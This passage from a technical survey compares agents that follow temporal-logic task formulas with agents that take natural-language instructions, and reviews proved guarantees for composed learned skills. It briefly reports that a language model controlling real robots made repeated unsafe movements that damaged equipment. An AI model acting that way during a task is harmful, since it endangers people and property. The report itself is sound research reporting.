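Cloete and colleagues compared PlatoLTL with three alternatives: dividing the parameters into cells, adding them to the observation, and using them to modify the encoded observation. In one environment, a four-legged robot walks between zones whose colours are parameters. PlatoLTL succeeded there in 94.9–99.7% of episodes, depending on the formula. In a grid where the agent has to reach given coordinates, it succeeded in 85.5–99.9%. The alternatives generally did much worse. Dividing the parameters into cells came closest to PlatoLTL in the grid, where the cells matched the squares.

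In the other two environments, a pair of drones flies to given positions, and a robot arm moves cubes to given positions and orientations. The agent almost never completes such tasks by chance, so it gets too little reward to learn from. PlatoLTL therefore has a second component, which adds a shaping term to the reward r:

r + γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

The potential Φ rises as the robot gets closer to its current target and falls as it gets closer to something forbidden. The added terms cancel over a whole run, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point, so the optimal policy stays the same. The measure of closeness can be crude, such as the distance between the gripper and a cube.

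Conjunctions such as "holding the cube, at position p" need more care, because a potential based on whichever condition is farther from being met would draw the gripper to a point between the cube and p. The designer therefore marks conditions that usually last once the robot has met them, such as holding something, and the potential guides the robot to those first. With shaping, the arm's success rate rose from near zero to 75.7–97.1%, and the drones' success rate reached 84.4–96.2%.

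Shaping helps an agent learn the tasks at all, and the predicate networks help it generalize to new parameters. When parameters vary continuously, a new value almost never matches a training value, but it can lie between values the agent has practised. Such values are easier to handle than those outside the practised range, where the network has no nearby examples. A new predicate would need a new network and more training.

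### Endless tasks and impossible subgoals

LTL2Action and RAD embeddings can't learn infinite-horizon tasks. Patrolling is only mildly new to methods that follow subgoals, because it repeats subgoals they have practised. In three LetterWorld tasks that ran for ten times the training length, GenZ-LTL averaged 209, 102 and 55 accepting visits, compared with 143, 48 and 19 for DeepLTL and 42, 23 and 10 for GCRL-LTL.

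Staying somewhere forever differs more from GenZ-LTL's training, where the agent never practises remaining at a target because each new subgoal is one it has not yet reached. DeepLTL and StructLTL do practise holding a condition, for 30 or 60 steps. When Jackermeier and colleagues had the robot reach red and stay there in 1,000-step episodes, StructLTL averaged 646 accepting visits, DeepLTL 563 and GenZ-LTL 412. *One Subgoal at a Time* reported the opposite order for GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL on a similar task that also prohibited the other three colours. In 10,000-step episodes without a violation, GenZ-LTL averaged 8,136 steps at the target and DeepLTL 7,337. Both differences are small relative to the variation between training runs, so neither result settles which method is better at staying.

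Practice with other subgoals doesn't help an agent recognize an impossible one, which is why GenZ-LTL relies on a time limit outside the network.

### Less to interpret, less foresight

The methods differ in how much of the task their networks receive, and this limits what can be unfamiliar to them:

| Method | The policy receives | What can be unfamiliar | Information about later subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
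| LTL2Action | The remaining formula | Operators, nesting, length, propositions | Yes |
| RAD embeddings | The remaining automaton | Its size and shape, propositions | Yes |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of sets of assignments | Length, new sets | Yes |
| StructLTL | A sequence of Boolean formulas | Length, new propositions, some new combinations | Yes |
| GCRL-LTL | One proposition | New propositions | No |
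| GenZ-LTL, reduced observation | Readings to reach and to avoid | Unusual layouts | No |

*One Subgoal at a Time* concludes that the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of propositions, not from the structure of the formula. The warehouse results support the point about combinations. But familiar input isn't enough for good performance. GCRL-LTL receives only one proposition at a time, yet it did worse than DeepLTL on the longer ZoneEnv formulas because it is slow and handles prohibitions poorly.

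A policy that sees less of the task is also less able to plan ahead, even on very short formulas. On F purple ∧ F green in ZoneEnv-NM, GenZ-LTL succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepLTL and 95% for StructLTL.

*One Subgoal at a Time* argues that foresight is useful only if the agent can observe the later targets. When agents could observe only half of the environment, GenZ-LTL had more successes and fewer violations than DeepLTL in both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. But in those environments, a poor choice of route usually only delays the agent. In ZoneEnv-NM, the agent only needs to know that green is still part of the task to learn that it should leave purple until later, even if it can't see a green zone.

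### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Each method has the best overall results in its own paper, and the choice of baselines and settings can produce large differences that have little to do with formulas. The clearest case is a ZoneEnv test in *One Subgoal at a Time* with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that the agent controls through eight joint torques. GenZ-LTL succeeded on 95% of episodes with the shorter formulas, and DeepLTL succeeded on 9%. DeepLTL had succeeded on 91% with the same formulas when it controlled the simple point robot, so the formulas don't explain its low score with Ant. Both methods kept their earlier settings and network sizes, and DeepLTL apparently never learned to control the legs well. Its 0% on the longer formulas therefore doesn't show that length was a problem.

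*One Subgoal at a Time* made every policy deterministic during tests, which also affected the results. When it instead sampled actions in LetterWorld from the policies' learned probabilities, as the DeepLTL paper had done, DeepLTL succeeded more often but committed more violations. *One Subgoal at a Time* argues that sampling can overstate success on tasks without prohibitions, since the agent may complete them by wandering. That concern is reasonable, but forcing a policy to act differently than it did in training can also understate what it has learned.

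LTL2Action's results depend heavily on which formulas the experimenters use to retrain it. Jackermeier and colleagues trained it in ZoneEnv-NM on formulas of the form ¬a U ((b ∨ c) ∧ …). It succeeded 75% of the time on a test formula of that form, but only 18% of the time on F red ∧ (¬red U (green ∧ F yellow)). DeepLTL succeeded 94% and 87% of the time on the same two formulas, so the second is only slightly harder. LTL2Action might have done much better on it with a different training set.

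The evidence also comes from only a few researchers and environments. DeepLTL, StructLTL and PlatoLTL share authors, and GenZ-LTL's code is adapted from DeepLTL's. Most tests use versions of LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, with a handful of formulas that the developers of one of the methods chose. The warehouse experiment has some of these weaknesses too, but it compares the same formula under two kinds of training, which provides the most direct evidence of how much novelty itself reduces performance.

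## Formulas or natural language as the way to give an agent its task

All the agents compared in the previous section received their tasks as formulas, but most people would rather tell a robot what to do in their own words. In slides on DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate call natural language intuitive but ambiguous and hard to assess. They call formal specifications precise, easy to verify and explicit in structure. The only drawback they list for formal specifications is difficulty of formulation, and they put a question mark after it.

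### What each form does well

The same formula serves as the agent's instruction, its reward function during training and the test of its success afterwards, so the three are always consistent. Jackermeier and colleagues consider this especially useful where safety matters. A program can also turn the formula into an automaton, show a user which stage the agent has reached, and detect a self-contradictory task before the agent starts.

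Supporters of formulas, such as Vaezipoor and colleagues, also argue that formulas provide an unlimited supply of training tasks. This is less of an advantage over the kind of English that many experiments use. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019), most work up to then used synthetic sentences, which a program generates from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary. Such sentences are just as easy to generate as formulas. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that the simulator can also check success automatically in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions like "go to the red ball". Still, every formula comes with such a check, while English has one only for the sentences a designer has prepared.

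Natural language has the advantage that anyone can use it and it is not limited to a fixed list of propositions. A person can ask for "something to wipe this up with" even if no designer provided a detector for such things. Models pretrained on text and images also have knowledge that the instruction leaves out, for example that a full cup should stay upright.

### One instruction, several formulas

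Take the instruction "bring the cup, but don't go near the stove until it is off". A formula for it needs at least three propositions: cup (the cup has arrived), near (the robot is near the stove) and off (the stove is off). Even with these fixed, the sentence has several plausible translations, and they disagree about simple cases:

| Formula | Nobody turns the stove off, and the robot brings the cup by another route | Someone turns the stove off and on again, and the robot then carries the cup past it |
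|---|---|---|
| F cup ∧ (¬near U off) | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| F cup ∧ (¬near U (off ∨ cup)) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| (¬near ∨ off) U cup | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

The operator U in the first formula requires the stove to be off eventually, which the English word "until" does not, although this formula looks like the most literal translation. If only the robot can turn the stove off, and must stand next to it to do so, the task is impossible. The second formula lifts the prohibition permanently once the stove has been off for one step. The third lets the robot near the stove only while it is off, which is probably what the speaker wants. The last two formulas also end the prohibition when the cup arrives. Extending it further could require the operator G and turn the errand into an infinite-horizon task.

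A person who writes the task as a formula has to choose between these readings, while an English sentence leaves the choice to the listener. Once the formula is written, anyone can check which reading the robot followed. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) translates instructions such as "go down that ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt" into LTL to specify exactly how their parts relate in time.

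But no formula specifies how close "near" is, which cup the speaker means, or whether a stove that is off but still hot counts as off. The designer of the labelling function decides all this, perhaps long before anyone gives the instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language is unambiguous only over its vocabulary of propositions, which can themselves be ambiguous. The formula also can't forbid spilling unless the robot has a detector for spills, so a robot that delivers an empty cup and leaves a trail of coffee satisfies it. The English sentence doesn't mention spilling either, though a pretrained model may infer that spilling is unwelcome and that a hot stove is dangerous. But a program can't use the sentence to check whether the model made those inferences.

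### The same tasks in both forms

Few experiments give otherwise identical agents the same tasks both as formulas and in natural language. *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the closest. The agent plays a cooking game in which it reads descriptions of its surroundings and picks commands from a list. Its task is to open a cookbook, prepare the ingredients as the recipe requires, and eat the meal. An existing agent called GATA received the recipe as ordinary game text. A modified version, LTL-GATA, also received it as a formula, which a simple hand-written program extracted from the text. Both trained on 20 or 100 games and played 20 new ones at each level of difficulty.

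GATA hardly used its instructions. On the two levels where Tuli and colleagues checked, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. It scored about the same when they deleted the instructions from the text, and no better when they forced it to open the cookbook first. LTL-GATA earned more points and completed more games than GATA.

This doesn't show that formulas are easier to learn from than English. LTL-GATA also received a bonus for each completed instruction, and its episodes ended when it violated one. Above all, formula progression removed the finished steps from its input. Without progression, LTL-GATA did worse than the agents that had no formula. Its network received the formula as a string of words, such as "eventually player_has_pepper and eventually pepper_is_cut", which is close to English. A recipe in plain English with the finished steps crossed out might have helped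 GATA just as much.

Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, used 162 tasks in an extended version of BabyAI, with instructions such as "pick up a yellow object that is not a box". They compared three agents:

- *Sentence only.* A single network received the screen image and the sentence. It succeeded about 80% of the time after 21 million training steps.
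- *Sentence and translator.* The agent had nine extended Q-functions, one for each colour and shape, and the language model GPT-4 translated each sentence into a Boolean expression over them. After 19 million steps of training the Q-functions without any language, it needed only 600,000 more to reach 92%.
- *Correct expression.* The agent had the same Q-functions and received the right expression directly. It also succeeded 92% of the time.

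The last two agents provide the cleanest comparison of the interfaces because they share the same skills. Once the translator had learned the mapping, giving the task as a sentence did not reduce the agent's performance. The translator needed feedback to learn it, because GPT-4 was given only arbitrary numbers as names for the Q-functions. For each sentence, GPT-4 proposed ten expressions. The agent tried each in 100 episodes and kept those that succeeded at least 92% of the time as examples for later translations. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as translator, the agent did no better than the single network.

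Cohen and colleagues also trained agents on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The agent with the translator did about equally well on both halves, while the single network did clearly worse on the new tasks. The single network's drop could be due to the sentences or to the lack of separate Q-functions, since it differed in both respects. The instructions came from templates and involved no order in time, so the experiment did not test the trouble that words like "until" and "then" cause.

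Formal notation can fail just as badly if the network has to learn its meaning from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to imitate recorded behaviour, giving it an LTL formula that described each recording. In a grid world, they then asked it for a red triangle, a green one and a blue one, in that order. Its average return was 0.04 out of a maximum of 1, and −0.84 on a task with a prohibition. These match the averages of the recordings, which came from random actions, so the network had apparently learned nothing useful from the formulas.

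Their own method used the same recordings to train a detector for each proposition. It then computed rewards from the new task's automaton and learned the task by reinforcement learning, reaching a return of 1.00 on both tasks. The method isn't zero-shot, and imitating random behaviour is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that a formula helps most when a program works out its consequences for the agent.

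### What robot policies do with their instructions

BabyAI reported in 2018 that the learning methods of the time needed a lot of data and generalized poorly. Most current work on language and robots uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a sentence into movements. These models build on networks pretrained on images and text, and often score well on standard benchmarks.

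A high score doesn't prove that a policy follows its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions and tested it on 24 household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the policy could usually guess the task from the image.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed a benchmark where guessing doesn't work, because most scenes allow many different tasks. They trained nine policies further on 3,750 demonstrations of 75 tasks. They then moved the objects, recombined familiar words into new instructions, or did both. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that had the best average:

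| What the instruction specifies | As in training | New layout | New instruction | Both new | As in training, but no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 98.8 | 42.5 | 58.1 | 40.1 | 6.3 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 68.8 | 20.6 | 16.7 | 9.4 |
| Waypoints and final orientation | 81.3 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Order, negation and "if … else" | 79.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 20.8 | 8.2 |

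The last column shows that π0.5 depends on the instruction. However, it seems to have learned whole sentences as labels for particular movements, since it often fails when the same words appear in a new combination. A separate score for whether the robot attempted the right thing fell almost as sharply, so clumsiness doesn't explain the drop. On new instructions about waypoints, none of the nine policies completed more than 2% of tasks. Guo and colleagues tried four remedies, including a stronger pretrained model, and none closed the gap. The policies had only 50 demonstrations per task, though, and a model trained on more varied data might generalize better.

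The stove instruction would be difficult for these models because it restricts how the robot does its task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from those about how to do it, and finds that current models consistently have trouble with the second kind. It suggests that models may use the instruction mainly to identify the task. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to changed directions and to an empty instruction, but little to rephrasing. Their tolerance of rephrasing is an advantage over formulas, where a misplaced symbol can change the task. But they also reacted little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. If a formula contained an unknown proposition, a program could detect the error at once.

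In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra looked at camera images and chose where to move each gripper, with no training on the tasks and no learned motor policy between it and the robot. Its average success rate over 2,100 trials was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard.

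Astra's lead came largely from open-ended tasks, where it succeeded 31.00% of the time, compared with 2.08% for DM0.5. It stacked blocks according to a spoken-style instruction in 40% of trials, while no public policy exceeded 2.7%. Its success rate was only 8.25% on long-horizon tasks, where a policy called GalaxeaVLA reached 32.25%, and 4.00% on precision tasks. In some failures, Astra had evidently identified the right action. For example, it picked the tile that matched its opponent's move in a tile game, but never completed that task in 50 trials.

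The ranking reflects more than how well each system follows instructions, because Astra's prompt also described each task and its scoring stages, and the public policies did not receive this text. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Information that a stove is dangerous would therefore not be enough to keep such a robot away from it.

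### Why the success rates can't be compared

DeepLTL completes many ordered tasks in ZoneEnv more than 90% of the time, and Astra completes 8.25% of long-horizon tasks in RoboDojo. This difference is almost no evidence that formulas work better than sentences, because the two systems also differ in many other ways. DeepLTL has an error-free labelling function, an automaton that tracks its progress and a vocabulary of four colours, and it practises in the same environment for millions of steps. Astra has to recognize objects in images, judge whether each step worked, and control two arms that it has never practised with. The robot's body alone can greatly affect performance, as DeepLTL's poor results with the four-legged robot showed.

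None of the experiments described here makes a fair comparison between formulas and English, though one would be relatively easy to run in ZoneEnv. Two agents would get the same observations, training tasks and automaton-based rewards, but one would receive the remaining task as a formula and the other as an English sentence. Testing both on new combinations would show whether the notation matters, and testing the second on sentences written by people who had never seen the templates would show how much performance drops when the English is freely worded.

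### Translating sentences into formulas

A mixed design lets the user write a sentence, translates it into a formula and gives the formula to an agent trained to follow formulas. The user doesn't have to learn logic, and the agent keeps its automatic success check and its record of progress. Translation can be accurate when the sentences are regular. With six examples, the largest GPT-3 model that Tuli and colleagues tried translated 93.2% of 234 cooking-game texts exactly, although a smaller one got every text wrong. New objects are harder, and *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) handles them better than earlier translators by using an intermediate form of LTL. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) adds statistical guarantees of correctness to the translation. But the stove request is still ambiguous, so the translator has to choose between its three formulas,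 and a guarantee of correctness assumes that someone has already decided which one is right. The agent will follow the chosen formula exactly, even if it is the wrong one. Because that formula is written down, the system can show the user what would happen if someone turned the stove back on, and ask whether that is what they meant. The definitions of "near" and "off" remain hidden in the labelling function, and a request that no proposition covers has no correct translation.

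## Whether guarantees on learned skills survive composition

An agent may fail to satisfy a formula even if the formula expresses exactly what the user wants. Most of the evidence about the agents described so far is measured success rates, whereas a guarantee is a proved lower bound on the probability that a policy satisfies its specification. Proving a bound from scratch for every new formula would remove much of the benefit of a zero-shot agent. Bounds proved once for each skill can instead be used to derive bounds for new tasks, but only for some ways of combining skills.

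### What a proof about one skill has to cover

For use in new tasks, a proof about a skill should take the form of a contract. The contract assumes that the robot starts somewhere in a set of entry states, and guarantees that, with probability at least p, it reaches a set of exit states within a time limit without touching anything forbidden. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed such contracts for verifying autonomous systems that contain neural networks, and *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies the idea to split the verification of a single large network into smaller problems.

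The bound has to hold from every entry state, not only on average. Suppose a skill for reaching green works from everywhere in the blue zone except one small corner, so it succeeds 99% of the time from a random position in the zone. If the skill for reaching blue always leaves the agent in that corner, the agent will always fail the task "blue, then green".

### Sequence, "or", "and" and "not"

What two contracts imply about a combined task follows from elementary probability, without any experiment.

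In a sequence, the bounds multiply as long as every exit state of one skill is an entry state of the next. Ten skills, each with a bound of 0.99, complete their sequence with probability at least 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. Their failures don't have to be independent, because each bound holds from whichever entry state the robot arrives in. But if each of the nine hand-overs has a 5% chance of leaving the robot outside the next skill's entry states, the bound falls to 0.904 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.57, because no proof covers what happens from there. The robot may do much better in practice, since a skill can also work from states its contract leaves out.

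Entry states include everything that affects the skill, not only the robot's position. In ZoneEnv-NM, entering purple removes the green zones, so no contract for reaching green can apply after a visit to purple. The prohibitions covered by the proof must also match those in the task. A proof that the blue skill avoids yellow does not show that it avoids magenta, so it is not enough for a task that forbids magenta. LTL-Transfer's refusal rule checks for this kind of mismatch.

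Bounds below 1 on the probability of success are of little use for tasks that never end. If a robot patrols forever and each leg has a bound of 0.99, the product of these bounds is below one half after 69 legs and approaches zero.

For "blue or green", the robot can choose one of the two skills and stick with it, which keeps that skill's bound. Switching between them at every step creates a new policy that neither proof covers. Imagine two neighbouring squares in a corridor, with A on the left and B on the right. A blue zone lies three steps to the left of A, and a green zone three steps to the right of B. With γ = 0.9, the learned values might be as follows:

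| Position | Blue skill: value of going left | Green skill: value of going right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.85 (correct value 0.73) | Right, to B |
| B | 0.85 (correct value 0.73) | 0.81 | Left, to A |

Either skill alone always reaches its zone, because its values are still highest in the direction of that zone. But a robot that follows the larger of the two values at every step goes back and forth between A and B forever. DeepLTL avoids this by keeping to its chosen sequence until the automaton changes state. GenZ-LTL switches only after a time limit, but a contract for the second subgoal would then apply only if the robot happened to be in one of the contract's entry states.

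Separate guarantees on two skills do not guarantee that one policy can do both tasks joined by "and". Suppose yellow zones surround the only blue zone. One skill always reaches blue by crossing yellow, and another always avoids yellow by standing still. Each succeeds with probability 1, yet no policy can reach blue and avoid yellow. The guarantees do combine if they apply to the same policy. A policy that reaches blue with probability at least 0.99 and avoids yellow with probability at least 0.99 does both with probability at least 0.98, because the two failure probabilities add up to at most 0.02. The task F blue ∧ F green is also easier, since the robot can visit the two zones one after the other.

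For "not", a proof that a skill reaches blue provides no policy for avoiding blue. It implies only that this skill is bad at avoiding it. Reversing the skill's actions would not be safe either, because moving away from one blue zone can lead into another. A proof that even the best policy reaches blue with probability at most 0.1 would help, because every policy would then avoid blue with probability at least 0.9. But training a skill doesn't produce such upper bounds. The Boolean task algebra doesn't guarantee avoidance either, because its "not blue" only requires the agent to end at some other goal, and the agent may pass through blue on the way.

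### Contracts in a labyrinth

In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Neary, Verginis and colleagues built a training method around the rule for sequences. The designer specifies entry states, exit states and a time limit for each skill. Either all or none of a skill's exit states must be entry states of any given other skill. The same skills are then available next, whichever exit state the skill ends in.

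This condition lets them replace the environment with a small high-level model. Its states are groups of environment states, such as a doorway, and its actions are the skills. Skill c leads to its exit with probability p_c and otherwise to a failure state that the agent can never leave. A plan in this model determines which skill to run next. The main theorem is that if every skill c succeeds with probability at least p_c from each of its entry states, then

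Pr(the robot completes the task) ≥ Pr(the plan reaches the goal in the high-level model).

The proof shows by induction that, for every sequence of skills that reaches the goal in the model, the corresponding runs in the environment are at least as likely. It requires only the bounds p_c, not knowledge of how the environment works. An extended version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), covers robots that observe only part of the environment, provided that some mechanism stops each skill when it reaches an exit.

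The bounds start out as unknowns. If the whole task has to succeed with probability 0.95, an optimizer finds the p_c with the smallest sum for which some plan achieves this, and these values become the skills' contracts. The method trains the skill that is furthest below its contract, estimates the skill's success probability from 300 trial runs, and solves the optimization problem again. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its estimate becomes the upper limit for its later contracts. The process ends when a plan reaches the required probability or when no set of contracts can.

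Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth with 12 skills for crossing its rooms, some of which contain deadly lava. Each action had a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one. The shortest route needed four skills and passed through the lava rooms. Two of these skills got contracts of 0.97, and the other two had to be almost perfect. After the maximum 500,000 training steps, the skill for the upper lava room succeeded only 88% of the time, so no plan that relied on it could reach an overall success rate of 0.95. The optimizer switched to a route around the lava with five skills, each with a contract of 0.99, and 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. Training then brought these skills up to their contracts. The model's predicted success rate closely matched the measured rate throughout.

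The extended version repeated the experiment with a robot that received only images of its immediate surroundings. The lava skill reached 0.94 and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, so the optimizer again chose the detour. In a third version of the experiment, the agent rolled a ball through a physics simulation, and the exit states restricted the ball's position and limited its speed to half a metre per second. A ball that reached the right place too fast would be outside the next skill's entry states.

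The experiment most relevant to unseen tasks used four labyrinths made from the same six rooms in different arrangements. Neary and colleagues trained three skills for the first labyrinth. In the second, the agent reused two of them and had to learn one more. In the fourth, it needed no training, and the high-level model predicted a success probability of at least 0.95 before the agent had taken a step there. The skills transfer because each skill takes as input the agent's position relative to that skill's entry point, and because a room behaves the same way wherever it is in the labyrinth.

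### What 300 trial runs can prove

The theorem is exact, but in these experiments the values of p_c are estimates. Neary and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality could turn the trial runs into a range with a stated confidence. If a share p̂ of n runs succeeds, the true probability is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/α) / 2n ),

except with probability α. For a plan with five skills and an overall confidence of 95%, α can be 0.01 for each skill. Even if all 300 runs succeeded, the bound would be about 0.91 per skill and 0.63 for the whole task. A sharper formula for runs without any failures gives 0.985 per skill and 0.93 for the task, which is still short of 0.95. Reaching 0.95 would take about 450 runs of each skill without a single failure.

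The trials also start from random entry states, so they measure average success, whereas the theorem requires the success probability from the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are rough, particularly in the physics simulation, which has infinitely many entry states. The method repeats its trials after each round of training and stops as soon as the predicted success is high enough, which favours lucky estimates. The close match between predicted and measured success suggests that these problems had little effect in the labyrinth. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but they don't establish a strict guarantee.

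### A car that can drive any sequence of turns

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) proves its contracts instead of estimating them. Its example is a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The track is made up of five types of segment: straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. Each type has its own neural network for steering, a region of entry states and a region of exit states.

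The guarantee requires two proofs. The first must show that from every entry state of a segment, the car reaches the exit region in bounded time without touching a wall. The second must show that every exit state is a valid entry state for any of the five segment types, since the car doesn't know which comes next. If both proofs succeed, the car can safely complete any sequence of segments. The model of the car contains no randomness, so each contract has a bound of 1, and so does a track of any length. The guarantee therefore covers endless driving, which it would not if each segment had a bound of 0.99.

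Choosing the regions is difficult because the two requirements conflict. If the entry region is too large, the car may crash when starting from some parts of it, and if it is too small, the previous segment may not end inside it. Ivanov and colleagues wrote a program that simulates many runs and finds the smallest boxes consistent with them. A separate verification tool then checks that the requirements hold from every state in these boxes, not just those in the simulated runs. The researchers needed three or four attempts with different reward functions before the controller passed verification.

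Their framework also allows for perception errors. The car can steer by lidar, and another network uses the readings to predict which type of segment the car is in. A sharp turn can look like a straight if the corner is out of range, so the car may briefly use the wrong steering network. The proof has to show the car is safe despite such mistakes. By contrast, most of the methods for following formulas assume a labelling function that is always right.

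The proofs depend on a simple, fully known model. It has four variables (two for position, one each for direction and speed), and the throttle is constant. The difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of laser rays, so the model uses 21 rays instead of the sensor's 1,081. The guarantee applies to these equations, which might not describe a real car on a wet floor. A new prohibition, such as a zone that the car must not enter on a particular lap, would also require new proofs.

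*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers* (2022) is more relevant to tasks written as formulas. It checks whether some sequence of already trained controllers satisfies a given LTL formula, and tests this on aerial vehicle navigation.

### Certificates for environments with noise

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, extend proved contracts to environments with random disturbances. For each skill, they train a second network alongside the policy. This network computes a certificate, a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state and meets three conditions:

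- V is at most 1 in every entry state.
- V is at least λ in every forbidden state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
- Until the robot reaches its target or V exceeds λ, the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed amount at every step.

V is never negative, and it is at least λ in every forbidden state. It starts at 1 or less and falls on average until the robot reaches the target, so the probability that it ever climbs to λ is at most 1/λ. Because V can't keep falling forever, the robot must eventually reach either the target or a forbidden state. It therefore reaches the target without touching anything forbidden with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

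Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound. They prove that any such V also shrinks on average by some factor β below 1 at every step. If the robot needs at least N steps to get from an entry state to a forbidden one, the bound becomes 1 − βᴺ/λ. The table compares the two bounds for β = 0.99 and the step size in their test environment. The last two columns are a calculation for ten skills in a row:

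| λ | Old bound | New bound | Ten skills, old bound | Ten skills, new bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.918 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The new bound helps most at λ = 100, where it lowers the upper limit on a ten-skill task's failure rate from about 10% to a little over 1%.

To combine the skills, the method translates the task into a graph without cycles, whose nodes are subgoals and whose edges are skills. It starts with a bound of 1 at the initial node and computes the other bounds in order:

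bound(v) = max over edges from u to v of bound(u) · p(u, v)

Here p(u, v) is the highest probability that the method could prove for the skill from u to v. The robot follows the single path with the best bound. This combines the rule for sequences with the rule for "or", in which the robot commits to one option. The task language, SpectRL, combines reach-avoid tasks only through sequences and "or", the two operations that separate proofs can support.

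The test environment is a square with nine rooms, where noise disturbs every step and the robot must not touch the walls. A policy trained on the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and no attempt to verify it succeeded. The method then tried to verify skills for moving between room centres, with a four-hour limit for each. Several attempts failed, including those on the simplest route, but three verified skills formed a path to the target.

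The proved bounds were low. For skills that start in the first room, the highest was 75.1%, so the bound for the whole path can't be higher than that. But in the runs that Žikelić and colleagues show, the robot never hit a wall, which suggests that the bounds were far below the true success rate. A bound of 75% corresponds to a λ of only about 4, where the new formula is hardly better than the old one. Dividing a route into more skills didn't always raise the bound. One skill that crosses two rooms had a bound of 57.7%, while two shorter skills over the same distance had a combined bound of only 0.751 × 0.714 ≈ 54%.

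The algorithm needs the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise. The state in this experiment has only two coordinates, whereas an agent in ZoneEnv observes 69 numbers and gets a new layout in every episode. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) takes a more realistic case and uses a sequence of certificates to prove that a simulated spacecraft with a learned controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour.

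### Why optimal value functions are not guarantees

The theorems about composed value functions can provide guarantees in simple cases when the values are exact. With DeepLTL's rewards, for example, the value is at most the probability of success, so a policy with a value of 0.5 succeeds at least half the time. A trained network only estimates the value, so its output doesn't guarantee a success rate unless there is a bound on its error.

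Small errors can make a composed policy fail completely. In the corridor example for the Boolean task algebra, walking towards the blue circle is worth only 0.2 more than first stepping the wrong way. If the network underestimates the first value and overestimates the second, each by slightly more than 0.1, the agent takes the wrong step. It then turns round correctly on the next square, returns, and makes the same mistake again, so one such square can trap it forever. Since every step carries a penalty and there is no discounting, the total penalty has no limit. The counterexample by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof shows that with random transitions, even exact value functions may not give the best policy.

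An optimal policy can also be unreliable. If the floor is so slippery that no policy succeeds more than half the time, even the best composed policy will fail at least half the time. The theorem concerns only how the policy compares with others, so a user who needs a success probability of 0.95 has to establish that separately.

### A floor on value, but not on safety

The generalized policy improvement (GPI) theorem depends less on ideal conditions, since it guarantees at least the value of the best stored policy even if no stored policy is optimal. But errors in the stored values reduce this lower bound, sometimes so much that it is no longer useful. In the corridor with squares A and B, the errors are 0.12 and γ is 0.9, so the bound drops by 2 × 0.12 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.4, although no policy there can be worth more than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the robot goes back and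 forth forever.

With exact values, the floor holds, but only for the total reward. Suppose a blue zone is two squares ahead of the robot, with a yellow square in between, and yellow has no weight in the reward. Every stored policy provably avoids yellow from any other square. The best of them walks around it and reaches blue in four steps, for a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. But GPI also evaluates first actions that no stored policy would take. Stepping into yellow and then following a stored policy reaches blue in two steps, for a value of 0.9, so the robot crosses yellow. The value rises, consistent with the theorem, but the robot no longer avoids yellow. A penalty for yellow would change the robot's choice only if it outweighed the difference of 0.17.

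To preserve the property, the agent would have to exclude unsafe actions before it compares values. The lower bound on value would still hold if the remaining actions always included the ones that the stored policies choose. But the agent would need a separate proof of which actions are safe in each state, because the value functions don't contain that information.
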